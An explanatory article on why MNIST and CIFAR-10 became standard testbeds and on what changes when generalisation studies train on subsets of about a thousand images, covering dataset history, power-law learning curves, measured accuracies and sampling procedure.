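# MNIST and CIFAR-10 as testbeds for small-sample generalisation studies

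## The two datasets and how they became standard

Researchers studying generalisation train a model on some examples, test it on others, and try to explain why success on the training examples carries over to new ones. Those who work on neural networks have run many of these studies on MNIST, a collection of small, labelled greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small, labelled colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both datasets are old and small, and the best current models label them almost without error. Theorists often use only a subset, training on a thousand images or fewer.

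### What a generalisation study measures

A model learns from the examples in its training set, and the number of these examples is the training-set size, n. The test set is a separate group of examples not used in training. Each example in MNIST or CIFAR-10 is an image with a label that names its class, such as "7" or "frog". Test accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly, and test error is the share it labels incorrectly, so 97% accuracy is 3% error. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on images outside its training set. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a model that labels every training digit correctly but only 90% of the test digits has a gap of 10 percentage points.

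An MNIST image is a grid of 28×28 pixels, stored as 784 brightness values. The simplest model, a linear classifier, computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the model has 10 × (784 + 1) = 7,850 adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural network adds one or more layers of "hidden units" between the pixels and the scores. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Without that function, the network would reduce to a linear classifier. A network with one layer of 1,000 hidden units has 795,010 weights. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, uses fewer weights by applying the same small group of them across the whole picture, so it can detect a stroke or an edge wherever it appears.

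Training starts from small random weights and changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training set. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent (GD) works out how the average loss L changes with each weight w, and then takes a small step downhill:

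w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the step size. GD computes L on the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead, so each step takes far less computation but is a little noisy.

A network interpolates when it gets every training example right, so that its training error is zero. Networks do this easily when they are overparameterised, meaning that they have many more weights than they need to fit the training set. The network with 1,000 hidden units has about 13 weights for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 795 for each if the training set shrinks to 1,000 images. A model with that many weights could memorise the labels and learn nothing useful for new images, and experiments have shown that networks can fit even random labels. Yet networks trained on real labels tend to generalise well, and the theories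 that researchers test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are mostly attempts to explain why.

Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, reported in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that a network with 300 hidden units had 4.7% test error on the digits and one with 1,000 had 4.5%. More than tripling the number of weights had not raised the error, and the paper called the low error of such large networks "somewhat of a mystery". LeCun conjectured that the weights shrink early in training, which keeps the hidden units on the nearly straight part of their curves, so the network behaves much like a linear classifier. As the weights grow, so does the network's capacity to fit complicated patterns. According to this conjecture, gradient descent itself limits the network's capacity, without any added constraint. LeCun acknowledged that the evidence was thin, and researchers still disagree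 about how much gradient descent explains the low error of large networks.

### MNIST: two populations of handwriting, mixed

MNIST stands for "Modified NIST", after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that collected the digits. LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had used smaller collections before, and *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, explains why they gave them up. Their first set had 1,200 digits from 12 writers. The writers were all cooperative friends of the researchers and wrote each digit in a box. The group usually trained on digits from six of the writers and tested on digits from the other six. Recognisers soon passed 99% accuracy, and the group dropped the set as too easy. A small training set does not make a problem hard by itself, since 600 digits were enough when the handwriting was tidy.

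Their next set had 7,064 training and 2,007 test digits from handwritten postal codes. Once test error fell to about 3%, comparisons between recognisers depended on only about 60 mistakes, and the researchers were uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty. They also found that more training data would have given much better results.

NIST had larger collections because the US Census Bureau wanted to know whether machines could read handwritten forms. In 1992 the two agencies ran a public test, described in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992). For training, participants received Special Database 3 (SD-3), which NIST had taken from forms that 2,100 census field workers filled in. The test digits came from similar forms that 500 high-school students filled in as a short class exercise. This test collection is called both Test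 Data 1 and SD-7.

Many entrants measured error rates below 1% on digits they held back from SD-3, but did much worse on the students' digits. Later accounts often give the error on the students' digits as "about 10%", but in the conference's own results it ranged from 1.56% to 20.72%, with about half of the systems under 5%. A person who labelled the first 10,000 of these digits got 1.57% wrong.

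NIST followed up with a cleaner experiment, using 500 writers from each population and one classifier, which compares a new digit with stored examples. It trained the classifier on 450 writers at a time and tested it on blocks of 50, within each population and across the two.

| Training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
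| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

When trained on the census workers' digits, the classifier made four times as many errors on the students' digits, but when trained on the students' digits, it did about equally well on both. So the students' digits were harder and more varied, and training on varied handwriting prepares a model for neat handwriting much better than the reverse. Wilkinson and colleagues suggested some reasons for the difference between the groups. The census workers who returned their forms were probably more motivated. The software that cut the digits out of their forms also failed more often, perhaps on the messiest ones, which would have left SD-3 cleaner than the real handwriting. And the students crossed their sevens far more often. Kodak, one of the entrants, cut its error from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to its training data.

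This was a serious defect for anyone studying generalisation. The methods that LeCun's group used adjust a model's capacity to the amount and complexity of the training data, and their justification depends on training and test examples coming from the same source. With SD-3 used for training and SD-7 for testing, a high test error could mean either that the model had overfitted or that the handwriting was different.

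LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges therefore mixed the two. They divided the 500 students into two groups of 250 and put one group's digits in a new training set and the other's in a new test set, almost 30,000 digits each. They then added census workers' digits until each set held 60,000, with no writer appearing in both. For their experiments they used all 60,000 training digits but only 10,000 test digits, half from each population, and these 10,000 became the standard test set. The other 50,000 were lost for 25 years. They also scaled each black-and-white digit to fit a 20×20 box, which produced the grey tones at the edges, and then placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28×28 field.

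In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced every MNIST digit back to its writer. Bottou recalled that the dataset was ready by the time he joined the original effort in the summer of 1994. *Cold Case* also corrects the name SD-1, which LeCun's 1998 paper and the MNIST download page wrongly use for the students' collection.

Yadav and Bottou's tracing matters for small subsets because it shows that the MNIST files are not in random order. The first 5,001 test images are all students' digits. The remaining 4,999 are much cleaner and come from just 48 census workers. The download page has these halves the other way round. Someone who tests on only the first thousand images to save time is therefore testing only on the harder population. In most of the training file, students' digits in random order alternate with census workers' digits grouped by writer. A census worker contributed a little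 over 100 digits on average, so the first 1,000 training images contain about 500 digits from only five or so census workers. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling before training on small batches, and the same advice holds for anyone who takes a subset.

### CIFAR-10: photographs from a web search

Like MNIST, CIFAR-10 was made to fix problems with an earlier collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Groups at MIT and New York University had built that collection by running every non-abstract English noun in a lexical database through several search engines and shrinking the results to 32×32 pixels. Each picture's only label was the search term that had found it, and search engines of the time often returned the wrong images. The owners of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it, according to the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

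Alex Krizhevsky, then a student at the University of Toronto, wanted reliable labels for part of the Tiny Images collection. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the Toronto group paid students by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. Each student took one class and removed the wrong pictures from those found under its name and under narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for "ship". Students kept a picture if the class name was a likely answer to the question of what it showed, if it looked like a photograph and not a drawing, and if it had a single prominent object of that class, which could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. The researchers checked every label themselves and removed duplicates, though others later found that some remained.

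CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks belong to neither "automobile" nor "truck". Krizhevsky randomly chose 5,000 pictures per class for training and left 1,000 per class for testing, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. The dataset is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

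A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. That is about four times as many as in an MNIST image, but the two datasets differ more in content. An MNIST image shows one pale digit in the middle of an empty background, while a CIFAR-10 cat can face either way, sit on any background and fill the frame or half of it. In Krizhevsky's first experiments, the models often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook an animal for a vehicle.

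### Why researchers settled on these two

The datasets became standard partly because their training and test splits are fixed. Everyone trains on the same images and tests on the same 10,000, so a new error rate can be compared with one from decades ago. LeCun kept a public list of results for dozens of methods in *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges). Deng (2012) compared MNIST's role in image classification to that of TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech long used as the test bed for speech recognition.

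The list also shows that MNIST error rates are hard to compare without knowing how the researchers preprocessed the images. Straightening slanted digits cuts the linear classifier's error from 12.0% to 8.4%, and the error of a network with 300 hidden units from 4.7% to 1.6%.

Both datasets are also free and convenient to use. LeCun and colleagues offered MNIST to people who wanted to try methods on real-world data without much preprocessing or formatting. MNIST's four files total less than 12 megabytes, and CIFAR-10 is a 163-megabyte download. Two widely used deep-learning libraries, Keras and PyTorch (through torchvision), can fetch either dataset with a line of code. Some older libraries also offer support. For example, the Java library OpenIMAJ has a reader for CIFAR-10.

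Balanced classes also help, because with equal numbers in ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy and no model can score well by favouring a common label. CIFAR-10 is exactly balanced overall, but Krizhevsky warns in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that its five training files are not, so a single file makes a slightly unbalanced subset. MNIST is only roughly balanced, with 6,742 ones and 5,421 fives in its training set.

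Speed may matter most to theorists, who need many runs. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a convolutional network to 94% test accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100, matching a human score on CIFAR-10 from 2011. Random choices in training typically make accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so confirming a 0.02-point gain from a change to the training method takes about 133 runs. Those runs would take 11 hours at five minutes each, which is usual for a standard network, but just over seven minutes in total with Jordan's method.

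Some studies need far more than 133 runs. Jordan cites one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained 3 million networks on CIFAR-10 to learn how the choice of training examples affects a network's outputs. Jordan puts each run at 34 seconds, which adds up to more than three years on a single A100. The same study would be impractical with models that take days to train.

Counts from different parts of the field show how widely researchers use standard datasets. According to Jordan, thousands of research projects use CIFAR-10 each year. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) found that 11 of 35 experimental studies used MNIST, more than any other dataset, and four used CIFAR. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) analysed records from Papers With Code, a website that tracked which datasets papers used,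 and found that the most popular 5% of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

Researchers who explain their choice of dataset tend to give practical reasons. *Point Cloud Network* (2023), which proposes a slimmer kind of network layer, used the CIFAR datasets as a compromise, for example, because MNIST was too easy to show a difference between the new layer and the old, and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, needed too much computing. Yet the paper's design choices all came from quick trials on MNIST. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), which compares ways to find difficult training examples, used both MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they were well established and earlier methods had used them. Choosing datasets for this reason makes them still more established. The practice has continued outside theory too, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025),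 on attacks that fool image classifiers, also included both.

### Error on the full datasets, and the turn to small subsets

By the time theorists took up these datasets in numbers, engineers had nearly finished with them.

| Dataset | Year | Model | Test error | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | Linear classifier | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| MNIST | 1998 | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% | 95 |
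| MNIST | 2012 | 35 convolutional networks combined | 0.23% | 23 |
| MNIST | 2020 | Three convolutional networks combined | 0.09% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2010 | Convolutional deep belief network | 21.1% | 2,110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2013 | Maxout network | 9.38% | 938 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2016 | Wide residual network | 4.0% | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | Network with automatically chosen image distortions | 1.48% | 148 |
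| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | Vision transformer | 0.5% | 50 |

The vision transformer was first trained on a far larger collection of other photographs, so its 0.5% on CIFAR-10 does not show what a model can learn from that dataset's 50,000 images alone.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes MNIST as widely considered too easy for current research, since the best models miss only a few pathological images. Differences between these models are also hard to measure. For a 1% error rate on 10,000 test images, Yadav and Bottou give a 95% interval of ±0.2 points. The same formula gives about ±0.1 at an error of 0.25%, so the intervals for two models with error rates of 0.20% and 0.30% overlap. Some of the remaining errors occur because a few of the labels are wrong. When two networks both reach 99.7% accuracy, there is little difference in generalisation for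 a theory to predict.

In a 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and concluded from the learning curve that still more data would help. Cutting the training set much further, to 1,000 digits, raises error rates enough for ordinary differences between models to show up clearly. It also makes it easy to fit every training example, which is the condition most of the theories address. Some calculations become practical too. A method that compares every training image with every other needs a table of 3.6 billion entries for the full MNIST training set, but only one million for a thousand images.

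Saturation is a weaker reason to use small subsets of CIFAR-10. Theory experiments often use plain networks without data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Krizhevsky's download page gives early baselines of 18% error for a convolutional network without augmentation and 11% with it. Errors that large leave plenty of room to compare methods on the full dataset, so researchers probably choose small subsets more because they need less computation and are easy to interpolate.

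Training on small subsets, however, weakens the comparability that made these datasets standard. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a review of methods for learning from little data, found that about half of the articles it covered ran experiments on CIFAR-10, and that most work in the area used custom cut-down versions of the popular benchmarks. CIFAR-10's official split fixes the 50,000 training images but not which 1,000 to use in a smaller study, so two papers that both report "CIFAR-10, 1,000 examples" may have trained on almost entirely different images.

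## Choosing the sample size, and what changes at a thousand examples

Anyone who uses a subset of MNIST or CIFAR-10 has to choose the number of images, n, before choosing which ones to keep. The value of n affects both how many mistakes a model makes and what we can infer about the model from them. Theory studies often use about 1,000 images, largely because larger samples take more computation.

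### The learning curve and its usual form

A learning curve plots test error against training-set size. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) define the error at each size n as the mean test error after training on many random sets of n examples, because any single set may give an unusual result. Many papers on neural networks also use "learning curve" for a plot of the loss during training, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.

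On logarithmic axes, the points of a learning curve often fall close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law:

error ≈ a · n^(−β)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, a is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and the exponent β sets how fast the error falls as n grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples, which is 5.7 times as many if β is 0.4 and 1,024 times as many if β is 0.1. You can roughly estimate β from two points on a curve. If the error is e₁ at n₁ examples and e₂ at n₂, then β = ln(e₁/e₂) / ln(n₂/n₁).

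More data cannot remove every error, since some test labels are wrong and some images are ambiguous. Researchers therefore often add a constant floor c to the power law, so that error ≈ a · n^(−β) + c. Viering and Loog report that this version often fits well in studies comparing several formulas, but they regard the power law as no more than a good candidate. In one study they review, covering 121 datasets, an exponential curve with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13.

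*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives both shapes from a simple model in which a learner gets a situation right only after seeing it once in training. If there are K equally common situations, the share still unseen after n examples falls exponentially, as about e^(−n/K). If a few situations are common and a long tail of them is rare, with the k-th most common having a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), the unseen share falls as a power law with exponent s/(1+s). An exponent of 0.4 then corresponds to frequencies that fall as k^(−1.67), and an exponent of 0.1 to k^(−1.11), a much heavier tail. Photographs plausibly have a heavier tail of odd cases than digits do, though the model is too simple to settle the matter.

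### Measured exponents for the two datasets

The best-known exponents for these datasets come from kernel methods. A kernel method labels a new image by its similarity to each training image, which it scores with a formula called the kernel. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) used two kernels that decline with the pixel distance between images, and averaged their curves over 400 runs. They found β ≈ 0.4 for MNIST and β ≈ 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with both kernels. Their tasks had two classes instead of ten, with odd digits against even digits for MNIST and five classes against the other five for CIFAR-10. They fitted the slope only over the last tenfold range of n.

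Both exponents are far better than the worst case. If a theorist assumes only that the correct answer does not change too abruptly between nearby images, the best guarantee is β = 1/d, where d is the number of input values. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that is about 0.001. Spigler and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how far each image lies from its nearest neighbour in the dataset. This distance shrinks with n as if the digits had only about 15 dimensions and the photographs about 35. By those figures, going from 1,000 to 60,000 digits brings the nearest neighbour about 24% closer, while going from 1,000 to 50,000 photographs brings it only about 11% closer. A method that interpolates between neighbours therefore gains less from extra photographs.

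With these exponents, cutting MNIST from 60,000 images to 1,000 multiplies the error by 60^0.4 ≈ 5.1, and cutting CIFAR-10 from 50,000 to 1,000 multiplies it by 50^0.1 ≈ 1.5. The factor is smaller for CIFAR-10 because these kernels already have a high error on the full dataset, which leaves little room for it to rise, and not because the subset is easier.

Neural networks gain more from extra data. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, trained three kinds of network on random subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10: a simple convolutional network, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input) and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. The last two columns of the table use each exponent to estimate the effect of cutting the training set to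 1,000 images.

| Method | β, MNIST | β, CIFAR-10 | Error multiplies by, MNIST | Error multiplies by, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, two classes (Spigler and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network (D'Amico and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| ResNet (D'Amico and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 17 | 8.9 |
| Vision transformer (D'Amico and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.21 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

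The exponent for CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.1 to 0.56 depending on the method, so the factor for a 1,000-image subset ranges from 1.5 to 9. The network figures also need care at small n. D'Amico and colleagues fitted almost all their power laws to training sets of about 26,000 images or more, and they trained no CIFAR-10 network on fewer than 4,000, so the last two columns extrapolate far outside the range of their data.

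Their account of why the power law appears also says where it should fail. As a network trains, its weights grow, and D'Amico and colleagues track this growth with a single measure of size, λ. Test error at first falls as k₁λ^(−γ₁) + q₁, along the same path whatever the value of n. A larger training set lets the network follow this path further, up to a best size of k₂n^(γ₂) + q₂. Putting the second formula into the first gives

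error ≈ k₁ · (k₂n^(γ₂) + q₂)^(−γ₁) + q₁

When n is very small, q₂ outweighs the term that contains n, and the error stays near the level of guessing. When n is very large, the error flattens at the floor q₁. The curve is a power law only between these extremes, with exponent γ₁γ₂. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, separate fits gave γ₁γ₂ = 0.53 × 1.01 ≈ 0.54, and a direct fit to the error gave 0.56.

Even between the extremes, not every experiment finds a power law. *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning* (2022) measured test loss instead of test error for small networks, on training sets from about 3,000 to about 30,000 images. On MNIST the loss of a convolutional network fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1, but on CIFAR-10 an exponential fitted better. A tenfold range of n is narrow for telling a power law from an exponential.

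### Accuracies measured near a thousand examples

These formulas can be checked against networks trained on about 1,000 images. Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 100 images of each digit. It reached about 90% test accuracy. When trained on random labels, the same network fitted its training set almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on test images.

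*Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* (Tahir and Katz, 2020) uses a similar fully connected network on MNIST and small convolutional networks on both datasets. Its training method first fits the images, then shrinks the weights while keeping the training loss constant. The closest match on CIFAR-10 to the 90% digit network is a fully connected network at the same n in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017). *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) trains a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 subsets of 10 to 1,280 images.

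| Dataset | n | Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | Fully connected, three layers of 128 (Salman and colleagues) | about 90% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | Fully connected, three layers of 100 (Tahir and Katz) | 89.0% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | Fully connected (Lee and colleagues) | 92.5% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | Convolutional (Tahir and Katz) | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Fully connected (Lee and colleagues) | 32.3% |
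| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Convolutional (Tahir and Katz) | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 640 | ResNet-34 (Arora and colleagues) | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,280 | ResNet-34 (Arora and colleagues) | 49.1% |

A fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits ordinarily scores around 90%, and a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs around 37%. A much lower score suggests a fault in the training, and a much higher one suggests extra data, distorted copies of the images or pretraining on other data.

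For fully connected networks, the kernel exponents predict surprisingly well how much error rises with fewer training images. Lee and colleagues' MNIST accuracies are 98.64% at 50,000 images, 97.71% at 10,000 and 92.52% at 1,000. The error rises by a factor of 5.5, from 1.36% to 7.48%, as n falls fiftyfold, while β = 0.4 predicts a factor of 4.8. On CIFAR-10, their network has 67.8% error at 1,000 images, and *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives 45.5% for a fully connected network on the full dataset. The ratio is 1.49, close to the predicted 1.5, although the two papers tuned their networks separately.

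Despite the agreement, the MNIST curve bends. Lee and colleagues' figures give a slope of 0.51 between 1,000 and 10,000 digits, but only 0.32 between 10,000 and 50,000. A power law with a floor passes through all three points if the exponent β is 0.67 and the floor is 0.88% error. A formula with three constants can nearly always be made to fit three points, so this is no evidence for the floor. It does show that the exponent depends heavily on the formula, since the same data give 0.44 without a floor and 0.67 with one.

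The ResNet's curve on CIFAR-10 bends the other way. Arora and colleagues' accuracies give a slope of 0.05 between 10 and 20 images, 0.10 between 160 and 320, and 0.20 between 640 and 1,280. D'Amico and colleagues' ResNet had a slope of 0.56 at tens of thousands of images. The networks and training methods differ, but the pattern suggests that at n = 1,000 a ResNet on CIFAR-10 is still moving away from near-chance accuracy, while a network on MNIST has already cut its error considerably.

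### Why studies settle near a thousand

Kernel calculations give the clearest reason. Lee and colleagues studied Gaussian processes, a statistical method that is the exact limit of certain infinitely wide networks. There is no gradual training. The predicted score for a new image is

k · (K + σ²I)^(−1) · t

where K is the n × n table of similarities between training images, k is the list of similarities between the new image and each training image, t holds the training labels, σ² is a small allowance for noise and I is the identity matrix. Solving this system takes about n³ operations. At 1,000 images that is about a billion, which a laptop can do in about a second. At 50,000 images it is 125,000 times as many.

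Filling in the table can take even longer than solving the system. According to *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (2018), the computation grows as n² times the number of layers times the number of input values, and on MNIST this step took longer in practice than the n³ step. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) used a kernel that matches an infinitely wide convolutional network trained in tiny steps, and took about 1,000 GPU hours to compute the similarities for the full CIFAR-10 dataset. A subset of 1,000 images would take roughly four to six GPU hours. The reduction is smaller than n² suggests because the method must still compare all 10,000 test images with each training image.

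Exact gradient descent also takes less computation, because a step on 1,000 digits needs a sixtieth as much as a step on 60,000. Tahir and Katz took up to 20,000 such steps per run on CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment ten times. They used 1,000 images to fit as many experiments as possible into their computing budget, and Salman and colleagues also cite a computational advantage. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) used 10,000 images so that gradient descent would finish in a reasonable time.

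Curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, is harder to measure than the slope itself. Salman and colleagues' network has 134,794 weights, so its full table of second derivatives would have 18 billion entries. Researchers usually estimate only the largest curvatures, by making repeated passes over the training set. Some related measurements also need a lot of memory. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) examined how a network's kernel changes when gradient descent takes steps almost too large for the curvature, and used only about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes because GPU memory was limited.

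Another reason is that the gaps between models are wider on small MNIST subsets. In Tahir and Katz's experiments at n = 1,000, the convolutional network beat the fully connected one by 5.5 percentage points, or about 550 of the 10,000 test images. On the full dataset, *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* reports errors of 0.88% for an infinitely wide convolutional network and 1.22% for an infinitely wide fully connected one, a difference of 34 images.

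This advantage does not keep growing as n shrinks. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained many networks on subsets ranging from a few images per class to the full datasets. The gaps between models were widest at intermediate sizes, because every model is close to guessing with very few images and the models approach a common level with very many. Some studies need a small n for other reasons. Drawing random weights until a network fits every example is feasible only for very small sets, and delayed generalisation on MNIST depends on a reduced training set.

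### What the error measures on a subset

On the full MNIST dataset, a good network's error depends only on how it handles the last fraction of a percent of the digits. With 1,000 training digits, a network has only about 100 examples of each class and must handle many styles of handwriting it has never seen. Its error then depends mostly on how well its inductive bias, the preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, makes up for the missing examples. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the picture, so it can apply what it learns about a stroke in one place to another. A fully connected network has to learn this from examples, and 1,000 digits are too few. This probably explains most of the 5.5-point gap.

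The error also depends on how well the network trained, not only on its inductive bias. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) compared two kernels with a convolutional network of the same design on CIFAR-10 subsets, using 20 random draws. The plain network did much worse than the kernels. When the researchers added batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals during training, it did better than both kernels. They suspected that the original network had simply trained badly. With only the first comparison, the kernels would have seemed to have a better inductive bias.

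Subsampling also raises the number of weights per example. A linear classifier has 0.13 weights per example on the full 60,000 training digits and 7.85 on 1,000. It can usually fit 1,000 digits perfectly, but it cannot fit all 60,000. Reducing the sample size alone can therefore move a model across the interpolation threshold, the point at which it can fit its training data without error. Bornschein and colleagues found no need to shrink the network for smaller samples. Their fully connected networks with layers of 1,024 to 2,048 units came close to the best result on CIFAR-10 at every training-set size.

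The higher ratio also brings real networks closer to the conditions of some theories. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which describes a network exactly in the limit of infinite width. They point out that the description holds when layer width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all networks used in practice are much narrower than that. A small subset reduces this mismatch. They trained convolutional networks with up to 4,096 channels on 1,000 images to classify house numbers as odd or even. As width increased, the error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's. Agreement between a network and its kernel on 1,000 images is weaker evidence for the kernel theory than it looks, because small training sets favour the theory.

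### One sample size is one point on a curve

Arora and colleagues compared a ResNet-34 with a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide 14-layer convolutional network, and their results show how much can depend on the sample size.

| n | ResNet-34 accuracy | Kernel accuracy | Kernel's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% | 0.7 |
| 40 | 19.5% | 21.3% | 1.8 |
| 160 | 28.3% | 30.5% | 2.2 |
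| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% | 3.4 |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 1.0 |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% | −0.3 |

Someone who tested only n = 320 would have concluded that the kernel was clearly better, and someone who tested only n = 1,280 that the two were equal, since the 0.3-point difference is well within the spread between runs. On the full dataset, according to Arora and colleagues, infinitely wide networks have 6 to 8 points more error than their finite counterparts. None of these results is wrong, but a result at one sample size can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Bornschein and colleagues found that large, well-tuned networks kept their ranking at every size, but they compared networks only with one another, not with kernels.

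Vyas and colleagues argue that researchers should compare exponents for this reason. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of similar images made by a generative model, and trained on telling dogs from horses. The network's exponent was 0.307, compared with 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel taken from the actual network before training. When they changed the network's width and learning rate, its exponent stayed between 0.262 and 0.333, above both kernels.

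A gap of that size has a large effect over a long range of sample sizes. Suppose that a network and its kernel have the same error at n = 1,000, with exponents of 0.307 and 0.213 respectively. At 50,000 images the kernel's error is 50^0.094 ≈ 1.44 times the network's. Suppose instead that the network starts with 25% more error than the kernel at n = 1,000. The two curves then cross at about 11,000 images, so a study that used only n = 1,000 would have favoured the kernel, even though the network has lower error beyond the crossing point.

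Training at several sample sizes takes less compute than it might seem if the sizes grow by a constant factor, as Viering and Loog recommend. If each size is double the last and compute grows with the cube of the sample size, all the smaller sizes together add only about 14% to the compute needed for the largest. If compute grows in proportion to the sample size, they roughly double the total.

The range of sample sizes matters more than the number of sizes tested. Suppose the error on CIFAR-10 is about 65% and each measurement is uncertain by about one percentage point, which is typical of the spread in Arora and colleagues' runs. Measuring at 1,000 and 2,000 examples then gives the exponent β only to within about 0.03, a third of its value if β is 0.1. Measuring at 250 and 4,000 gives it to within about 0.01.

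## Drawing the subset and measuring the error

The accuracy a researcher measures with one subset of 1,000 images depends partly on chance, through the images drawn, the random initial weights, and the images in the test set. A sound procedure measures the resulting variation and averages out as much of it as possible.

1. Fix the label budget, which is the total number of labelled images the study may use for anything except the final test.
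2. Draw that many images at random from the official training set.
3. Set aside some of them as a validation set, for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Then retrain on the whole subset with the chosen settings.
4. Measure accuracy on the official 10,000 test images, the same ones for every method, after all the choices are final.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new subset and a new seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as initial weights and batch order.
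6. Report the spread of the results as well as their mean.

### Balanced or simple random draws

A simple random draw selects images without regard to their labels. Each image drawn from CIFAR-10 has a one in ten chance of being a frog, so a draw of 1,000 contains 100 frogs on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5. In a typical draw, the smallest of the ten classes has about 85 images and the largest about 115. A balanced draw takes exactly 100 images from each class.

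Balancing the classes makes little difference at 1,000 images, and Bornschein and colleagues went back to simple random draws after balanced ones brought no reliable gain. It matters much more for tiny subsets. A random draw of 20 images misses at least one class about 79% of the time, and a model can't learn to recognise a class missing from its training set. Balanced draws avoid this. Simple random draws, however, match the assumption in most theories of generalisation that training examples are drawn independently. On MNIST, balancing also changes the mix of digits slightly, because a random draw of 1,000 images has about 112 ones and 90 fives.

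### Validation images count towards the budget

Suppose someone trains on 1,000 digits but chooses the learning rate by testing on 5,000 others. The study has used 6,000 labels, and someone with that many could have trained on all of them. At the slope of Lee and colleagues' MNIST results between 1,000 and 10,000 images, that would have cut the error by about 60%. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not have chosen the learning rate so reliably. Either way, "accuracy with 1,000 examples" makes the method look better than it would be in practice.

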